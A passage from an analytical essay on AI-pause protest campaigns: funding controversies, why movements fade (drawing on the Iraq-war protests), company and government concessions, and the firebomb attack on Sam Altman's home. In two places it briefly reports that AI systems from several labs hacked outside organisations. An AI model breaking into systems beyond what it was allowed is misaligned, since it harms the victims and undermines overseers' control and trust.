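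He also objects that sponsored organising makes genuine support look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thinks they did so partly because the public opposition looked authentic, and that it would have carried less weight if AI safety groups had spent the previous months organising it. He says a politician who notices 5,000 campaigners hopes they represent many more voters, but that they are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks if an organisation recruited them.

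Leicht also fears that extremists will discredit experts. Most of the public knows little about AI safety and may judge the whole field by its most visible protesters, especially if the same donors fund the protesters and the researchers. He would prefer a variety of narrow groups that can credibly speak for particular people. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material, and he suggests artists could do something similar on copyright.

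### How his predictions have fared

The objection about changing policies is weakest against a demand for a pause. "Stop training more capable models" mentions no particular model or number of calculations, so it goes out of date more slowly. A law would need those details, but most supporters can leave them to the people drafting it, just as the nuclear freeze marchers did not have to know how to count missiles. Leicht's own example supports this reply, because the Leave campaign won its referendum with a simple demand. Britain then spent more than three years arguing about what leaving meant, and pause campaigners should expect something similar if they win.

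Stop the AI Race has also moved from asking for conditional promises to asking for a treaty, with no obvious revolt among its supporters. Its turnout in San Francisco then fell, but there is no sign that the new demand was the reason. This is only a mild test, because both demands aimed to stop the same race.

Leicht's point about invisible progress is harder to answer. Campaigners can count laws and signatures, and a treaty would be a clear achievement, but the nuclear freeze campaign could count hundreds of town meetings while the superpowers went on building weapons. Even if product launches stopped, companies might still be training more capable models, so supporters would have to rely on inspectors to tell them whether a pause was working.

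The evidence that broader causes are taking over AI campaigns is mixed. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), an invitation to Pull the Plug's march on 5 December, blamed an "extractive, individualistic system" and promised a procession from Notting Hill Carnival and DJs in Trafalgar Square. It listed PauseAI among the groups involved. This is close to what Leicht predicted. Yet PauseAI and Stop the AI Race still want a pause, so broader causes seem to have taken over some joint events but not the organisations. A group can also draw a mixed crowd without a coalition. Stop the AI Race had a single official demand in July, but Financial Express reported that its marchers complained about rising rents, job cuts and the environment as well as existential risk.

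Some politicians have proposed more than vague rules. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Private persuasion may have mattered more than the marches, since Sanders had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in February.

Leicht's fear about extremists came closer to happening in April 2026, when police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home and reporters found that he had posted on PauseAI's chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, and nobody seems to have measured whether it damaged the reputation of AI safety researchers. Disruptive but non-violent groups can sometimes help moderate ones. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, whose supporters blocked major roads. The public disliked its tactics, but Social Change Lab,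 in its research, credits the group with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then made progress. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public sees the moderates as clearly separate, but doubts that it would happen in AI safety.

### Who pays for the protests

Opponents have called the 2026 protests manufactured. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, put the word "protests" in quotation marks when describing September's events in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed campaigns about AI risk as propaganda funded by "unaccountable dark money".

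The most detailed accusations concern Irreplaceable. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reported that Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week and that its strategist, Jeremy Ornstein, also worked for the Center for AI Safety. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had said Irreplaceable originated from the Center. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have funded much AI safety work, including the Center's. Irreplaceable does not name its funders on its public pages.

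Each organiser was to cover about a dozen campuses, so 100 campuses would have needed eight or nine people. If Irreplaceable had employed them all from its launch to the walkout, their pay would have come to around $130,000, which is a lot for a student group but very little for a national political campaign.

Other groups have similar connections. Humans First began as part of the Center for AI Safety, according to the Miami Herald. Humans in Control takes donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but not from founders or top executives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on the AI safety movement. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one collaboration it paid for had 1.6 million. PauseAI, by contrast, has operated with very little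 money.

This is good evidence that some organisers receive a salary and that rich donors support parts of the movement, but it is not evidence that anyone paid people to march or that the marchers were insincere. A rich backer hiring crowds would probably have hired more than a few dozen people. Most large campaigns have paid staff, and the Medicare campaign also needed outside organisers. The data centre results would also be hard to fake, because people voted by secret ballot.

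Secrecy about donors is a fairer criticism. Without a list, nobody can check whether a donor has a commercial interest or has influenced a group's demands. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the industry-backed Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, does not have to disclose its donors either. But secrecy does more harm to campaigners who want to look like a grassroots movement than to an industry lobby. Irreplaceable could answer much of the criticism by publishing the names of its large donors.

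Narrow groups of the kind Leicht recommends can also face the same charge. Humans First has a distinct conservative identity, but reporters traced it to the Center for AI Safety. People who discover such a link may feel more deceived than they would by PauseAI, whose name makes its purpose obvious.

### Marchers who like most AI

Some people who fear superintelligence are enthusiastic about almost everything else AI can do. One first-time protester at the February march in London expected superintelligence to kill everyone if companies built it, but thought AI would otherwise be good for humanity. The protester supported a pause by international treaty, despite expecting the pause to hurt the economy.

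The marcher enjoyed walking with people who wanted to prevent extinction, but felt the day was mostly a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. One speaker complained about monopolies and another about powering data centres with nuclear reactors. The marcher chanted "Pause AI" but not "Pull the plug" or "Stop the slop", and disliked a chant insulting technology workers. They said they might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not if PauseAI organised it with a group they disliked.

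Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, has a similar worry. He told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, and gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. Both sides can have a point, since a data centre may use little of a country's water and still strain one town's supply. But campaigners who think the complaint is nonsense will find it hard to join a protest about it.

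A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied to the marcher that the protest was mainly for journalists and the public, and that sharing it had increased turnout without diluting the message much. Another participant had started a chant about extinction near the front and felt that this alone made coming worthwhile. PauseAI UK's members also argued at length online about whether to use "techbro" as an insult, and those against it seem to have won.

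A partner that brings 150 people easily makes up for a handful who stay at home. But people who believe AI will kill everyone have an unusually strong reason to become organisers, so losing even a few of them could do disproportionate damage. One solution is to hold separate marches and let people choose. PauseAI UK held its own march in London in November, and it seems to have drawn more people than Pull the Plug's march two weeks later, even though many organisations backed the later one.

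## Why campaigns fade

Between 6 and 10 million people marched in hundreds of cities on the weekend of 15 February 2003 to try to stop the invasion of Iraq. Hardly any of them faced conscription. The invasion began less than five weeks later. American opponents of the war still drew a huge crowd to Washington in 2007, but by late 2009 their protests drew a few hundred people, even though the United States had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq and was sending more to Afghanistan.

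A movement whose members have no direct stake can grow very large and then nearly disappear while the policy it opposes continues. In the American case, the best-documented reason is that many marchers saw their own party win power. Supporters may also leave because the campaign has won a small victory, because the emergency it warned of has not arrived, or because someone has committed violence in its name.

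### How the Iraq War movement shrank

To explain the decline of the antiwar movement, political scientist Michael Heaney and sociologist Fabio Rojas collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco (*The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, 2011). They also interviewed 40 movement leaders and observed planning meetings, vigils and lobbying days, according to the University of Michigan's *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011).

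The researchers counted more than 100,000 people at the largest of these protests, on 27 January 2007, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Econlib (2011) quotes. Over the three years, the share of demonstrators who called themselves Democrats fell from about half to about a fifth. Much of the change came during Barack Obama's first year as president. Democrats made up 37 per cent of demonstrators in January 2009 and 19 per cent that November, while the share who were members of third parties rose from 16 to 34 per cent.

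Heaney and Rojas argue that many Democrats had marched partly because they opposed President Bush. Democrats with stronger anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend. The Democrats then won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008, which removed much of this motive without ending either war. In a later book, which ZNetwork quotes, Heaney and Rojas say the movement shrank in response to "a party victory" rather than a policy victory.

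Democrats leaving accounts for little of the decline. If half of a crowd of 100,000 are Democrats, and only Democrats leave until they make up a fifth of those remaining, the crowd still has 62,500 people. A protest of 500 with the same share of Democrats has only 400 other people, down from 50,000, so almost all the non-Democrats left too. Comparing the biggest march of the period with an ordinary protest exaggerates the loss, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

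Heaney and Rojas argue that when Democrats left, they took organisations with them. As groups close to the party withdrew, the movement's broadest coalition collapsed, and the movement fragmented into smaller, more radical groups that were less able to recruit everyone else. This is plausible, since people rarely march unless somebody contacts them, but it is harder to measure than party membership. In a post that First Things (2010) reproduced, Rojas claimed only that partisanship explained the decline "in part". The surveys also missed everyone who had stopped coming, and some angry Democrats may have kept marching but stopped calling themselves Democrats.

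### Other explanations for the decline

An alternative explanation is that the protests failed to prevent the invasion. This probably discouraged some of the 2003 marchers, because people are more willing to protest when they think it can work, and these were the largest protests many of them would ever see. But it doesn't explain the timing very well, because the Washington march of January 2007 took place almost four years after the invasion.

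A better alternative explanation is that the war in Iraq seemed to be ending. American deaths there fell from about 900 in 2007 to about 150 in 2009, and in late 2008 the Bush administration agreed to withdraw all American troops by the end of 2011. A Democrat who didn't protest in 2009 might have been judging the war on its merits. But that doesn't explain why so few people protested against the war in Afghanistan, where American deaths roughly doubled that year. The financial crisis also gave people something else to worry about, and Heaney and Rojas suggest that some Democrats moved on to health care reform.

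The movement also had internal problems. Heaney and Rojas's *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008) examines a split between its two main coalitions, United for Peace and Justice and the more radical ANSWER. The coalitions had parted by the end of 2005, but this did not prevent the big march of 2007.

Partisanship is probably a large part of the explanation, because it fits the timing and the change in who came. More recently, PsyPost's *Study finds partisan hostility drives protest participation in the United States* described three large studies in which Americans were more likely to protest when they felt threatened by the other party. Some who marched against President Trump's policies in October 2025 may likewise stop marching when he leaves office.

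A campaign can still gain from ties to a party, which can give it votes in Congress. Good Authority, a political science site, compared the antiwar movement with the conservative Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street. The Tea Party was the most successful of the three and the closest to an existing party, although it was never as large as the antiwar movement at its peak. But supporters who join a campaign because of a party may also leave because of it.

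### Whether AI restraint has become a party matter

In the United States, support for restricting AI has not yet split along party lines, but the most ambitious bills have come from the left. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the Democrat Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to data centre construction. If these become the best-known proposals for restricting AI, Republicans who distrust Sanders may come to distrust the restrictions too.

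But AI also has prominent critics on the right. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing of advanced AI systems. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence. The 99 senators who voted that year to protect state AI laws included nearly every Republican.

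Democratic and Republican voters were not far apart in 2025 either. In Gallup's poll that year, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. The Pew Research Center found that 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. These polls are more than a year old and did not ask about a pause, so they don't rule out a wider gap now.

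Pew did find one partisan difference that resembles the Iraq case. About 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Those figures might well reverse under a Democratic president. If that president promised to take AI seriously, many left-leaning protesters could stop marching before the president had signed anything.

Felix de Simone, the PauseAI US organiser, told Transformer that climate change had become politically polarised in America and that AI campaigners had to avoid this "at all costs". Keeping the demand bipartisan makes it harder to mobilise people, because anger at the other party is one of the few things that reliably gets Americans to protest. I think bipartisanship is still worth it for a campaign that wants a treaty, since a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate and would have to survive changes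 of government.

Surveying the same organisers' marches before and after the 2028 election would show how partisan the crowds are. Heaney and Rojas could detect Democrats leaving the antiwar protests only because they had started counting them before they left.

### When a small concession is enough

A concession can shrink a campaign by satisfying its moderate supporters. Suppose 400 of 1,000 marchers want a halt to frontier training and the other 600 would settle for outside testing. If the government requires testing, the 600 may stop marching, leaving a smaller crowd whose demands sound more extreme. The nuclear freeze campaign faced a similar problem when politicians adopted its language but kept funding missiles.

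The same concession can also help a campaign to grow. By requiring tests, the government would be admitting that AI is dangerous enough to need them, and people who thought protest was pointless would have some evidence that it can work. If 100,000 sympathisers had stayed at home because they thought protest was pointless, the campaign could replace the 600 supporters it lost by recruiting fewer than one in 100 of them. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how many supporters want only the tests, and on whether the campaign gets credit for winning them.

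AI companies have moved towards the campaigners' position. In March 2026, marchers in San Francisco asked laboratories to promise to pause if the others did. In June, Anthropic said a real pause would require companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him (Ingham, *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, 2026).

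Turnout in San Francisco rose between March and July, after the first of these statements, and fell between July and November, after the second. Neither change is good evidence of whether concessions encourage or discourage protesters, because the news, the organisers' demand and the number of cities protesting also changed.

Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were moving too, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued. A few hours later, Altman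 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest AI model is real but far short of a pause. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei, in an essay, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He also said six weeks was substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

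In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported much of the legislation Dario Amodei proposed but thought Anthropic's standards were woefully inadequate. He wanted Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant company and country joined it. This is a good question for campaigners to press, because the objection about authoritarian states mostly disappears if those states stop too.

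Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or could check when training began. The company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, before the essay presented it to the public. The newsletter accepted that something had probably been delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a promise that outsiders can't check is an especially awkward concession for a campaign, because organisers can't tell supporters whether they have won anything.

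It also isn't clear that protesters caused the delay. Amodei said Anthropic was holding itself to a higher standard, and the delay followed months of news about AI systems hacking companies. OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Campaigners can still cite both decisions as evidence against the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible, since two of the leading companies did slow down, at least briefly.

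Governments have mostly conceded the principle of restricting AI but put off setting limits. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

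On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and has indicated that this should come before a British AI bill. A campaign supporter could reasonably decide to wait and see what the compact contains, and so not protest for a year. Campaigners could instead quote him on their placards and ask why there is no bill.

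Partial concessions already exist, but there is no sign yet that they have satisfied many supporters. The latest concessions came after both PauseAI UK's November march and Stop the AI Race's, so the two groups' next marches will be a better test than any evidence available now.

### When attention moves on or a deadline passes

Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public interest in a problem often follows a cycle. People discover the problem with alarm and expect a quick solution, then realise how much a solution would cost, and some become discouraged or bored. Another problem then replaces it in the news. The first problem may be no less serious than before, and the laws and organisations created while interest was high often survive.

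AI has not reached the end of such a cycle. KTVU lists five disclosures of AI hacking, or attempted hacking, between 21 July and 28 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each had a system that hacked at least one other organisation, and Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. The fifth disclosure was about attempts to hack a Canadian government website, but investigators could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. New incidents can keep attention on a problem for a long time, but they can also become routine, and a later break-in with no obvious victims may get less coverage than the first.

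Campaigns that warn of a near deadline also run the risk that the date will pass without the predicted event. A mass following is much less likely than a committed core to survive a failed prediction. William Miller, an American preacher, persuaded tens of thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844. His followers settled on 22 October, and some left their crops in the fields. When nothing happened, most drifted away, though a small remnant reinterpreted the date and later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

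AI forecasts differ from Miller's because researchers argue for them from evidence and usually give a probability. A forecast of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2030 is not proved wrong if humanity survives. Suppose a supporter starts by giving this forecast and a forecast of no danger a 50 per cent chance each of being right. If 2030 passes safely, the supporter should still give the first forecast a 47 per cent chance. If the campaign had said 90 per cent, that figure would fall to 9 per cent. Confident warnings are more exciting, but campaigns that make them lose far more credibility if nothing happens.

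When a campaign warns of a 10 per cent chance of disaster by 2030, supporters may remember the date and forget the probability, and opponents will encourage them to. A short deadline can also exhaust people before it passes. Somebody who gives up a job to campaign through what they expect to be a two-year emergency may be unable to afford a fifth year, even if the danger is as great as ever.

Failed predictions are only a possible cause of decline for now, because the best-known deadlines are still in the future. AI has also improved fast enough to make many sceptical forecasts look worse than the alarming ones. Campaigners could protect themselves by tying their warnings to conditions rather than dates. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, makes an extremely confident claim but gives no date.

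### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old from Texas of the attack and say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building and kill the people inside, according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. Police said he was carrying kerosene and a document stating his opposition to AI. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that he faced charges including attempted murder and that a judge in July set a date for his preliminary hearing.

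PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all other violence. It said the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years, none an explicit call to violence, and that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had never held a role in the group or attended its events. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack. Stop AI, a separate group that favours civil disobedience, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would.

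An earlier alarm came in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Goldman (2026) writes in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that he had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had earlier expelled both of Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law.

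Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argues that the greater danger is frightened people acting alone, with no community to restrain them or offer a peaceful alternative. Both could be right, since the same warning might lead a thousand people to attend meetings and one to commit violence. Two incidents can't show whether organised campaigns make violence more or less likely overall.

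Campaigns have some control over their language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, a video maker, just over two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. According to Transformer, Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

### When extreme tactics help moderates

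Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. This flank could make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested these possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about the climate.

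Each participant read about two groups. The researchers varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims, and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics included damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of the second group, which lobbied, organised petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

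| Climate experiment: views of the second, peaceful group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Support for it | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics helped the peaceful group slightly, by about four points on what appears to be a 100-point scale, but the group that used them lost support. The second measure of action covered only what people said they would do. Radical aims made no reliable difference to support for the peaceful group, which suggests that PauseAI does not make milder reformers more popular just by asking for more than they do.

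The result seems to conflict with six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business. In those experiments, extreme protests made people identify less with the movements behind them. But people who turn against a group that behaves badly can think better of one that doesn't, if they can tell the two apart.

Simpson and colleagues accept that their design favoured this contrast, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They expect moderates to benefit more if they publicly separate themselves from the radicals, and to benefit less, or even be harmed, if opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. None of the scenarios involved an attempt to kill a named person at home, so we can infer little from the experiments about how people respond to such an attack.

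The AI campaigns have done well on the first condition. They condemned the attack at once, and PauseAI had broken with Stop AI's founders long before. The second condition is harder to control. PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race have confusingly similar names, Stop AI members joined the March protest in San Francisco, and journalists could connect the suspect to PauseAI with a screenshot. Few people who saw the headline would have read on to learn about the suspect's 34 messages on a public server.

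Some people outside the campaigns celebrated the firebomb attack. Transformer found social media users joking about it and asking where to contribute to the suspect's bail. Others had reacted similarly to the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. A campaign could recruit people this angry, but they would be hard to keep peaceful and might frighten off everyone else.

The attack did not visibly shrink the marches. More people came to Stop the AI Race's protest in July than in March, and PauseAI's London protests kept growing. Any damage may have been greater among people considering joining or politicians deciding whether to meet a campaigner. Elmore was flying to Washington that week for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she started getting questions about the firebomb when she landed.
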